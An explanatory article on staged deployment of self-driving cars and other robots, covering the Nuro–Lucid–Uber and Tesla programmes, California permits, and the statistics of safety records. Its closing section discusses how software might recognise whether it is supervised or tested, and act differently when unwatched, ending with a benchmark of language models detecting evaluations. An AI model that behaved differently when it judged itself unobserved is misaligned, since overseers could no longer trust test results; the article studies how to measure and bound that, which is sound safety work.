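# Staged robot deployment, from simulation to unsupervised operation, and what each stage reveals to the machine

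## What are the stages between a simulator and an unsupervised robot?

In staged deployment, a robot that could injure people moves through a series of settings, from computer simulation to ordinary work among the public, with weaker safeguards against its mistakes at each step. Driverless cars are the best-known case. Nobody can show from a design alone that a car will cope with every junction, so its developer gathers evidence where an error would do little harm and uses it to justify driving where an error would do more.

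A stage is a period of testing or operation with its own setting, guard and limit on possible harm. The guard is whatever stops a robot's mistake from becoming an injury. It may be a trained person within reach of the brake, a remote supervisor, a fence, a speed limit, or the simulation itself.

The scheme works only if the robot behaves in the next stage as it did in the last. Engineers have long had reason to doubt this because the settings differ. Real rain scatters laser light in ways a simulator only approximates, and a child on a scooter does not move like a foam dummy. A less familiar reason for doubt is that the robot's sensors pick up some of what changes between stages, and control software that has learned from data could in principle come to act differently from one stage to another without anyone intending it. A stage's recognisability is how well the best possible observer could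 identify it, given only what the robot receives.

### From the simulator to the street

Companies divide the path in different ways, and some repeat or skip a step, but most programmes for cars pass through roughly six stages.

In simulation, only the driving software is real. A program computes the positions of the car and everything around it, generates the camera images and laser returns the car's sensors would pick up, and passes them to the software. The software outputs steering and braking commands, a model of the vehicle's physics computes where those commands would put the car a fraction of a second later, and the cycle repeats. Simpler simulations leave out the images and give the software a list of nearby objects, which tests its planning but not its perception. No person needs to intervene, because a simulated crash does no real damage, and engineers can rerun one near-collision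 thousands of times with the pedestrian stepping out slightly earlier or later. How useful the results are depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the world in what the robot senses and how its actions play out.

The next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, adds real hardware to the simulation. The car's actual computers, and sometimes its brake and steering units, sit on a bench or in a parked vehicle while a simulator supplies their inputs, so the worst likely outcome is a broken part. This exposes faults that a pure software test cannot, such as a processor that overheats and responds late, or two suppliers' components that interpret a signal differently. Such mismatches could arise in the braking system of the robotaxi that Nuro, Lucid and Uber are developing. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*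 (2026), Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's vehicle splits the braking between its electric drivetrain and its hydraulic brakes while sensors report how much braking force is available. An engineer can simulate a failed sensor on a bench and see whether the car would still have stopped. Lucid lists hardware-in-the-loop simulation among the checks that every system goes through before deployment.

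A closed course is a private track or hall with no members of the public. The vehicle, its momentum and the road surface are now real, but the hazards are staged, using dummies on rails or staff who drive a second car through a junction at an agreed moment. Engineers can stop the run, and the people at risk are employees who know that a test is under way. Developers can also combine this stage with simulation in mixed-reality testing, where a real machine moves through a real place but senses some simulated objects, such as a pedestrian that a car must brake hard to avoid.

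Some developers also run the software in shadow mode, where it controls nothing while a human drives, and record what it would have done.

On public roads with a safety driver, everything around the car is real, including people who never agreed to take part. The safety driver is a trained person in the vehicle who can take over at once. People can now be killed, because this safeguard depends on human attention. In March 2018, a test car from an earlier Uber programme struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Developers also reduce risk by restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and times in which a system is approved to work. For example, under an earlier edition of the California DMV permit list, Mercedes-Benz's system could operate only on named freeways and highways in daytime,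 at up to 40 miles per hour, outside heavy fog and snowstorms. Nuro's could operate in two counties at all hours in fair weather, including light rain.

In the next stage, nobody sits in the driver's seat, but people still watch the vehicle from an operations centre or from a car that follows behind. Some remote staff are drivers, who steer and brake over a data link. Others are assistants, who leave the driving to the software but respond when it requests guidance, such as whether it may cross a solid line to get round a stopped lorry. Both respond more slowly than a safety driver in the seat. A remote assistant may be able to help a car that has stopped because its software cannot determine how to proceed, but can do almost nothing about one that pulls out in front of a motorcycle.

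The border with the last stage is therefore less sharp than the companies' announcements suggest. Operation is unsupervised with respect to a given mistake when no person is watching closely enough to prevent it, even if remote help exists. A car with an empty driver's seat and an attentive remote assistant is supervised with respect to blocking a fire station for ten minutes, but unsupervised with respect to a collision that develops in one second. In full commercial service, people watch less closely even for slow mistakes, and keeping an error from causing an injury depends almost entirely on the car's own competence and the limits of its design domain.

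### One robotaxi through the whole sequence

A joint project by Nuro, Lucid and Uber passed through nearly all of these stages in about sixteen months. Nuro, a Silicon Valley company, writes the driving software. Lucid builds the car, an electric SUV called the Gravity, and Uber supplies the passengers. The software is "Level 4" on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, meaning it drives without a human ready to take over, within the conditions it was designed for.

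When Lucid, Nuro and Uber announced their robotaxi programme in July 2025, a prototype was already driving itself on a closed circuit at Nuro's Las Vegas proving grounds, according to the release in Automotive World's *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber partner on next-generation autonomous robotaxi program*. Nuro planned to build its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, from simulation, closed-course tests and supervised road driving. Lucid delivered the first cars of the engineering fleet that September. At the end of October, people were still driving them manually on the road, a Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025).

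Lucid (2026) announced in January that autonomous driving on public roads had begun in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025, with trained operators supervising the prototypes. Electrek (2026) reported that by April 2026 selected Uber employees could summon a car through the ordinary Uber app. This extended the risk to passengers, while a safety driver in the front seat remained the safeguard.

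Nuro received permission to test without a driver that spring. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* dates the permit to May, while InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates it to April and adds that it covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties and allows testing in light rain and fog. The permit amended an older one. According to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*, Nuro had held a driverless permit for six years, but only for a low-speed delivery vehicle. The company said it was not quite ready to use the new permission, and it did not do so for about half a year.

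Meanwhile, Nuro had tested its cars with nobody aboard on a closed course in Las Vegas, in staged situations that included pedestrians crossing and other vehicles failing to give way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026). Closed-course testing therefore came twice in the sequence, before and after supervised driving on public roads. The second round tested one change, the empty cabin, away from the public.

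On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that they had begun empty-seat testing on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all in Santa Clara County, one of the two counties the permit covers. RTTNews' *Uber, Lucid, Nuro Begin Robotaxi Testing In San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Lucid has delivered more than 100 cars for this phase, though Engadget noted that it was unclear whether all of them would take part from the start. Employees are to be the first passengers without a safety driver. The companies had promised a public launch in 2026 but have moved it to the first quarter of 2027. According to Infobae, Andrew Chapin, Nuro's chief operating officer, told Axios that the delay was insubstantial and was due to refining the product and completing the last permits.

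Infobae reported that the cars that now drive empty have newer hardware and software than the cars that drove with an operator. Upgrades between stages are ordinary engineering practice and probably make the car safer, but they also mean that part of the supervised record comes from an earlier version of the car.

The older stages continued after the new one began. In Houston, where the partners plan to open later in 2027, the same model of car still drives with an operator at the wheel. A plan Nuro filed with the Texas Department of Public Safety covers both arrangements. An "In-Vehicle Safety Operator" monitors the car when it has a driver, and a "Remote Assistant" monitors it when it has none. Which mistakes a person can still catch will depend on how many cars each assistant watches and how quickly the assistant could stop one.

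### Tesla's mixed fleet in Austin

Tesla took a less orderly route in Austin, Texas. It launched a robotaxi service there in June 2025, at first mainly for influencers and a few selected customers, with a safety operator in the front passenger seat. An operator in that seat can watch the road and order the car to stop but cannot reach the pedals, which makes this a weaker safeguard than a conventional safety driver. In December, Tesla tested cars with no one in the front seats. In January 2026, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, announced rides with "no safety monitor in the car", as Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reported. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said a small number of unsupervised cars would operate alongside a larger fleet that still carried monitors.

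It is unclear whether those few cars were strictly unsupervised, because observers saw another vehicle following them. One early rider guessed on video that Tesla was using it for validation, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that no one had officially confirmed its purpose. The taxi was still supervised if the people in the following car could stop it, but not if they were only filming. BGR also relayed a report that the software ignores a passenger who pulls at the steering wheel, which would mean the passenger could not take over in an emergency.

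The unsupervised part of the fleet stayed small for months. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited an outside count, the Robotaxi Tracker, which had identified 37 Tesla robotaxis in Austin but never more than eight without a monitor. Four of those eight had not been seen in the previous 30 days. Spotters may miss cars that are still driving, so these figures are only a rough guide. By 20 August 2026, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In November, Tesla announced Cybercab rides in Dallas, the second city after Austin to have them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla's Robotaxis* (2026). Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard could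 act as a safety driver in the usual sense.

For some months, Tesla ran similar cars in the same city with and without a person in the front seat. This overlap allows a comparison that would be impossible if the whole fleet had changed stages on a single day. The comparison would be fair only if both groups had the same software, streets and hours, and if the following car did not simply take over the monitor's role.

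### What the rules divide, and what they leave out

California, where Nuro is testing, sorts permits largely by who sits in the car and who pays. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry the public in it. The table lists the combinations as of spring 2026, when Nuro was collecting its permits.

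| Activity | With a safety driver | With no driver |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on public roads (DMV) | Testing permit with a driver | Driverless testing permit |
| Carrying the public free of charge (CPUC) | Drivered pilot | Driverless pilot |
| Operating outside a test programme (DMV) | Deployment permit | Deployment permit |
| Charging fares (CPUC) | Drivered deployment | Driverless deployment |

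A company can therefore be at different stages at the same time. Nuro obtained a DMV permit for driverless testing and CPUC permission to carry passengers with a safety operator aboard, so its car could drive empty but could not yet carry the public without an operator. Nuro (2026) had asked the commission in April to admit the Gravity to the drivered pilot, arguing that this would broaden the data the state collects for its permanent rules. A paid driverless service needs further permits from both agencies.

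Far fewer companies hold the later permits than the first one. Movemnt's 2024 figures list 31 companies permitted to test with a safety driver, six permitted to test without one, and three permitted to offer the technology commercially. The California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver* requires a separate application for driverless testing. As it stood in March 2024, the rule also required a communication link to a remote operator who could talk with anyone inside the vehicle.

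The DMV has since rewritten its regulations. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reported that some provisions took effect on adoption and others follow in phases. The clearest change is that heavy trucks may now enter the sequence, starting at its lowest stage. Dnistran, in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*, reported in August 2026 that two companies had received permits to test them, so far only with a safety driver. When Nuro received its permit, Tesla had not applied for the driverless testing permit, according to InsideEVs.

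Companies must report their testing on California's public roads, Movemnt noted, but not their simulations, their work on private roads or their driving in other states. Nuro's empty-car rehearsals in Las Vegas are exempt because they take place on private roads and outside California. The regulator therefore gets routine figures for the middle stages but must ask developers about the earlier ones.

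The main engineering guidance on road testing is narrower still. SAE J3018, which SAE International revised in 2020, covers prototype cars of Levels 3 to 5 on public roads with a safety driver, which it calls an in-vehicle fallback test driver. It gives advice on how to choose and train that person, plan test routes and working hours, and prepare the vehicle and its software. Its scope excludes closed-course testing, simulation (except to train the drivers), tests of single components, and finished products. It also excludes cars under a remote fallback driver, on the ground that too little was known about such testing in 2020 to support even preliminary advice. J3018 therefore applies to one of the six stages and gives no guidance on testing once the safety driver leaves the car.

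### The same path in the air

Some aircraft take the same path as cars. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the United States Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Its dogfighting programs began in simulation. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in simulated aircraft in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to nil.

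Learning-based programs first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. The first flights were mixed-reality tests, in which the real jet manoeuvred hard against simulated opponents. Over 21 flights, ending in September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It then tested the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to nose-to-nose passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

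Two safety pilots in the cockpit could switch the program off throughout, and DARPA reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. When Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, a safety pilot still sat in the other seat.

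## How much safety does staging buy, and on what assumption?

Staging keeps harm small while developers know little about how often the robot makes dangerous mistakes. It also gives them a record from which to estimate that rate before they relax the safeguards. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate both benefits and to show what the second one assumes.

### Limiting harm while little is known

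Call a mistake a dangerous error if it would cause a crash unless something stopped it. The number of crashes to expect from a whole programme is then a sum over its stages:

expected crashes = Σ (miles driven × dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the guard misses)

Simulated miles add nothing to the expected harm. If a car makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles and a safety driver catches 95% of them, the developer should expect five errors and 0.25 crashes over 50,000 miles. Without the safety driver, the developer should expect five crashes, 20 times as many.

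Mileage matters just as much. A hundred such cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year without supervision, would have about 500 crashes in the first year, so it is better to discover the error rate while the fleet is small. Multiplying each term by the average harm per crash accounts for severity. A low speed limit then reduces the total harm even if it prevents no errors.

The share of errors the guard misses depends on the error rate. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a safety case for road tests must consider how well human supervisors will handle the particular failures they face. A driver who has to take over every few minutes is likely to stay alert, but one who has watched the car drive well for weeks may look away, or react late and wrongly. If engineers cut the error rate from one per 10,000 miles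 to one per 100,000, but the share the driver catches falls from 95% to 50%, the crash rate stays at one per 200,000 miles and the better software has made the test no safer. Developers therefore have reason to supervise safety drivers more closely as the software matures, at least until it is good enough that a lapse of attention seldom matters.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car makes dangerous errors at the same rate r on every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. This probability falls as r rises, and reaches 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if no event occurs in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

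After 50,000 clean miles, the bound is 3/50,000, or one dangerous error per 16,700 miles. That is enough to reject the car with one error per 10,000 miles, which would have had only a 0.7% chance of driving that far without one. It is not enough to show that a car drives as well as a person. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, put the human rate in the United States at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 530,000 miles, so a car within the bound could still crash about 30 times as often.

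The result also depends on which events the developer counts. If the record covers only crashes with a safety driver aboard, it measures the car and the driver together. If the driver catches 95% of dangerous errors, one crash per 16,700 miles means about one dangerous error every 830 miles. The developer must therefore also count the errors the driver caught, which takes judgement because nobody can see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't braked.

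Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome from the logs, though the answer depends on the model they use. The logs must also distinguish between kinds of failure, such as a needless intervention by the car's safety monitor and a hazard the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad found that when the logs record only that something failed, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

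In the rule of three, 95% confidence means that a car with a failure rate at or above the bound would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test. This is easily confused with the probability that this particular car is below the bound, because both are called confidence. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The second is a Bayesian probability, which also depends on what engineers had good reason to believe about the car before it drove.

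### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

In a 2016 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving alone could show that self-driving cars are safe. Their benchmark was the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

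This is the most lenient test because it assumes a perfect record. The table includes the mileage for two harder tests. For the last row, Kalra and Paddock also required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it were real.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
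|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a record with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through road testing alone before releasing them. Developers would need other kinds of testing as well, some uncertainty would remain at launch, and regulators would need pilot schemes and rules they could revise as evidence came in.

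Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since driven nearly the minimum distance. By the end of June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, 50 million of them in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Clubic noted that this is still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) described one fatal crash, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after a passing car hit him and drove off. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate in the RAND calculation includes deaths regardless of fault.

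The evidence is far stronger for ordinary crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to keep monitoring a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

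The RAND estimate concerned proof of safety before release, so Waymo's mileage does not refute it. Waymo drove most of those miles while operating a service, which it had to start without the proof they would later help provide. A developer or regulator in that position needs a way to decide how much further operation the record so far can justify.

### Letting limited operation earn wider operation

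Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, offer a method for this decision. They ask how likely a fleet is to complete a stated amount of further operation, such as the next year, without a mishap caused by its self-driving functions, rather than what its lifetime accident rate will be.

The idea has a precedent in aviation. An aircraft type may make tens of millions of flights after perhaps a thousand test flights, far too few to support a forecast for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification needs to cover only the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a forecast for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

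The calculation begins with a probability P that the system has no design fault capable of causing a mishap. Engineers have to justify this number before operation starts, based on the quality of the design work and the checks they have made. If P is 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the system is flawed. After a mishap-free period, the method updates P with Bayes' theorem. It doesn't assume how often a flawed system would have mishaps, and instead uses the rate that makes the forecast most pessimistic.

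That rate is moderate, because a badly flawed system would almost certainly have had a mishap already, and a slightly flawed one would probably get through the coming period without one too. If the coming period is five times as long as the past one, the most pessimistic assumption is a flaw that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far.

If 90 of 100 systems are sound and 10 have this flaw, all the sound ones and about seven of the flawed ones get through the past period without a mishap. About six of those seven will have a mishap in the period to come. Six failures among the 97 survivors is a risk of about 6%, which leaves the 94% confidence in a mishap-free future that Bishop and colleagues report.

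The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that meets a required level of confidence. To be 95% confident over five times the past operation, a developer needs a P of 0.92. A less certain developer can take shorter steps. With a P of 0.82 the horizon equals the past operation, and with 0.5 it is one-fifth as long. Operating experience contributes most to confidence over these short steps. A horizon 100 times as long as the past operation needs a P of 0.95, so almost all of the confidence in such a distant forecast has to come from what engineers knew beforehand.

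A regulator will want the horizon in months, which depends on how fast the fleet grows. With a fixed fleet and a horizon five times the past operation, two clean months support the next ten. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its present value when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. One clean year then supports only about another year and a half. Faster production shortens the horizon further. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer doubles its output after five years, and the horizon immediately falls from 7.2 years to 5.8.

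A planner can limit such drops by expanding the fleet gradually. Bishop and colleagues consider a pilot fleet of five industrial vehicles that runs for two years before regular production begins. If ten new vehicles then start work every month, the horizon drops to 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

Safety is harder to establish for cars on public roads, because nobody can credibly claim a high probability that such complex software contains no dangerous fault. For the earliest tests, Bishop and colleagues start from a weaker assumption, 80% confidence that the car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. Over a short test, a car with that accident rate is nearly as safe as one with no dangerous fault.

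If the regulator requires 90% confidence that a test will be free of mishaps, the test can cover three times as much operation as the fleet has already completed. One car that runs for a month without a mishap justifies running three cars in the second month, and those justify nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 vehicle-months, which justify another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the threefold rule is a good approximation for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

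A single mishap erases all the confidence that the method has built up. The paper defends this for early operation on the grounds that a serious accident within the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, and the method cannot yet handle them.

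The other limit, which matters more for staging, is that the calculation assumes the probability of a mishap per trip and the mix of trips will both stay the same as in the past period. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a vehicle with a fixed task in a mine or a factory. For road cars that receive frequent upgrades, the assumption holds only for short periods, unless the developer can show that each change left the car at least as safe as before.

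A related method, proposed in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018), chooses where to test the car next. It keeps a running estimate of the risk on each group of routes at each time of day. It rules out any setting whose estimated risk, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds a fixed tolerance, and sends the car to the remaining setting expected to be most informative. As the estimates improve, the margin shrinks and riskier settings become available.

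In a numerical experiment with a month of recorded driving, the algorithm needed 100 deployments, while random choice needed 564. The average probability of a risky event was 2.4 per thousand with the algorithm and 4.6 per thousand with random choice. The recorded traffic stood in for a self-driving car, so the experiment tested only the method for choosing settings. Arief and colleagues warn of "local confidence", in which a precise result from the safe settings is weak evidence about the others. They also assume a "static but unknown capability", meaning again that the car does not change.

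### When the record does not carry over

Running the 50,000-mile test on two hypothetical cars shows why that assumption matters. One makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, with or without a safety driver. The other makes one every million miles under supervision, but one every 10,000 after the safety driver leaves.

| | Same rate throughout | Lower rate under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 50,000 supervised miles | 5 | 0.05 |
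| Expected crashes if the driver catches 95% | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Chance that at least one error shows | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| Expected crashes in the next 50,000 miles, with nobody watching | 5 | 5 |

For the car with a constant error rate, the developer is almost certain to see the problem during staging, with an expected 0.25 crashes. The other car has a 95.1% chance of a clean record, from which the developer would infer, using the rule of three, an error rate below one per 16,700 miles. That bound holds for the supervised miles, but the car's error rate exceeds it afterward.

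Extending the test would not solve this. Five million supervised miles would probably produce about five errors and a good estimate of one per million, but only for the supervised rate. A third car that makes one error per million miles in every stage would have exactly the same chance of a clean supervised record as the changing car, however long the test, so a developer cannot tell from the record which of the two they have. The developer needs some other reason to believe that the rate will carry over, or must watch for a change after the transition.

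A car's safety record can fail to carry over to new conditions for innocent reasons. Developers tend to begin in easy places at quiet hours, then move into heavier traffic and new areas. Waymo's long record comes from cities with practically no snow, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* pointed out, so it gives little guidance about a northern winter. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities to improve how the cars handled construction sites. Even the favourable insurance study found that Waymo's cars, which crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, crashed 4% more often in Austin. A small sample may explain some of that gap, but a regulator in a new city could not assume that the average would apply there.

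Other causes lie in the vehicle or the test procedure. A software update can introduce a fault, and developers may upgrade a car between stages, as Nuro and Lucid did. A cautious safety driver can also distort the record by taking over before an awkward merge becomes dangerous, which leaves few examples of how the software would have completed it. Without a safety driver, the car has to finish every such manoeuvre itself or stop and wait for remote help.

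When operating conditions change, developers may still be able to use part of the old record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it still counts. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue through spring and summer. Weather and traffic data indicate that difficult situations will fall from 14% to 9% of its driving. From this, an assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no more likely to fail per driving scenario than before.

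The aim is to show that the probability of failure per scenario is below one in a thousand. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, a deliberately pessimistic calculation gives 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises this to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 old scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 new ones would. Further old scenarios add less and less, because they don't remove the assessor's doubt about how the two seasons compare.

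This example favours staged deployment, because the car moves from harder conditions to easier ones and its software stays the same. A robotaxi programme usually moves from easy streets to difficult ones and from a strong guard to a weak one, so an assessor would have less reason to be 90% confident that the next stage is no worse. Miles from earlier stages could then count for much less.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their confidence with facts about the outside world, such as how often it rains and how dense the traffic is. Those facts help with most of the innocent changes, but they would not help if the software reacted to the safety driver's presence. A car could then behave differently after the driver left, even on the same streets in the same weather.

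## What does it mean for a machine to recognise a stage, and how can that be measured?

People use "recognising a stage" for three separate facts about a system, and often take evidence for one as evidence for another. First, the inputs may differ between stages, as when a seat sensor reads "occupied" only on supervised drives. Second, the software may represent that difference internally, so that an engineer could tell the stages apart by inspecting its intermediate calculations. Third, the software's behaviour may depend on the difference. For example, a car could brake later after its safety driver leaves, without having anything that deserves to be called awareness.

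A controller with a single rule can have stage-dependent behaviour. Suppose it computes a risk score x from the distance and closing speed of the object ahead. It also receives a signal s, which is 1 when somebody sits in the driver's seat and 0 when nobody does. It brakes when

x + 0.2s > 1

The car brakes once x passes 0.8 if a person is in the seat, but only once x passes 1 if the seat is empty, which may be too late. A learning algorithm could arrive at this rule if most of the emergency stops in its training data came from drives with someone in the seat. The rule is a sum and a threshold, and nothing in it represents a test. Conversely, software can copy the seat signal into a diagnostic file and never use it for driving.

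Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, found that a robot arm's behaviour depended on the stage. They trained the arm's control network to push a T-shaped block to a target position, using camera images and a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. They then trained simple classifiers to tell simulated inputs from real ones using the network's internal values. The classifiers were 100% accurate where the network first encodes what it observes, and still 74% to 93% accurate at the last internal step before the movement command in the four versions examined. Later layers work only from what earlier layers pass on, so they can lose information about the setting but cannot add any, and a network with no use for that information could have dropped it.

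Information about the environment was useful to the network because the same push had different results in the simulator and in the real world. To study this, Wei and colleagues used a second simulator in place of reality. When they removed the visual differences between the two simulators but left the physics different, the robot succeeded less often, and adding a label for the environment restored its performance. When the physics matched, removing the visual differences helped. It can therefore be good engineering for a robot to act differently in different stages, and hiding the stage from it may make it worse at its job.

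### The best possible observer

Recognisability concerns the inputs alone, so engineers can define it without knowing anything about the software's internals. Take one trip as an episode. Its input history h is everything the driving software receives: images, laser returns, speeds, clock times, map data, and whatever the software has stored from earlier trips. Let P(h) be the probability of that history in one stage and Q(h) its probability in another, with the same software driving in both. The total variation distance between the stages is

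d = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|

It is 0 if every history is equally likely in both stages, and 1 if no history can occur in both.

Now show an observer one history, drawn from either stage with equal probability. The best strategy is to name the stage in which that history is more likely, which gives the right answer with probability ½ Σ max(P(h), Q(h)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, so the sum simplifies to

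best accuracy = (1 + d)/2

Suppose a car briefly loses its satellite positioning signal on 30% of closed-course trips and 10% of street trips, and the trips are otherwise indistinguishable. Then d is 0.2, and the best observer is right 60% of the time. Over ten independent trips, an observer who answers "closed course" after two or more losses is right 79% of the time. Software that keeps data between trips may therefore easily distinguish stages that look alike on one trip.

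The distance also limits how much behaviour can differ between the two stages. If the same software runs in both, the probability of any action can differ by at most d. Suppose the probability of hard braking were higher on the closed course by more than d. An observer could then judge the stage from braking alone, answering "closed course" whenever the car braked hard, and beat the best possible accuracy. This is a contradiction, because the software computed its braking from the same history.

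This guarantee holds for any software, however opaque, provided the developer does not change it between stages. The guarantee covers the machine's actions but not their consequences. A car that brakes as before will still slide further on ice, and it will hit a pedestrian its sensors do not detect.

### What near-chance accuracy still allows

Even if an observer is right only 51% of the time, d = 0.02, so an action could be up to two percentage points more common per trip in one stage than in the other. This limit is useful for hard braking that occurs on 10% of supervised trips, because the rate without supervision must then be between 8% and 12%. It is almost no limit on dangerous errors, because they are so rare that a rise of two percentage points would be a large increase.

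If a trip is ten miles long, 100,000 trips cover a million miles. Human drivers have about two reported crashes in that distance, according to the figures Kalra and Paddock used.

| Best observer's accuracy | Distance d | Most extra trips with a dangerous error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | 100 |
| 50.001% | 0.00002 | 2 |

The hypothetical car that drives worse once its safety driver leaves would make one dangerous error in 100,000 supervised trips and 100 in as many unsupervised ones. Such a car could exist even if the best possible observer identified the stage correctly only 50.05% of the time. To limit the possible gap between the two error rates to the human crash rate, a developer would need the best possible accuracy to be about 50.001%. Distinguishing that figure from 50% would take roughly ten billion labelled trips.

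The bound describes the worst case. Software reaches it only if its extra errors fall on exactly the histories that reveal the stage, and most software is probably far from doing so. A small d is still desirable, but it cannot replace evidence about the error rate.

Very different situations can also produce the same average accuracy. A d of 0.02 could come from a faint hint on every trip, or from an unmistakable sign, such as a calibration target beside the track, that the cameras record on 2% of trips.

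### Training a classifier on logs

Nobody can calculate d directly for camera and laser data, because there are too many possible histories. Engineers can estimate it most directly with a classifier. They collect equal numbers of logs from two stages, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. If 99% of the logs came from supervised driving instead, a classifier could score 99% by labelling every log "supervised".

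If the classifier labels a fraction *a* of the new logs correctly, *d* is at least 2*a* − 1, allowing for sampling error. An accuracy of 50% may mean that the stages look alike, or that the classifier was too weak or had too few examples to find the difference.

Most published measurements concern language models, whose developers worry about evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project of LASR Labs and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to classify each record as one or the other.

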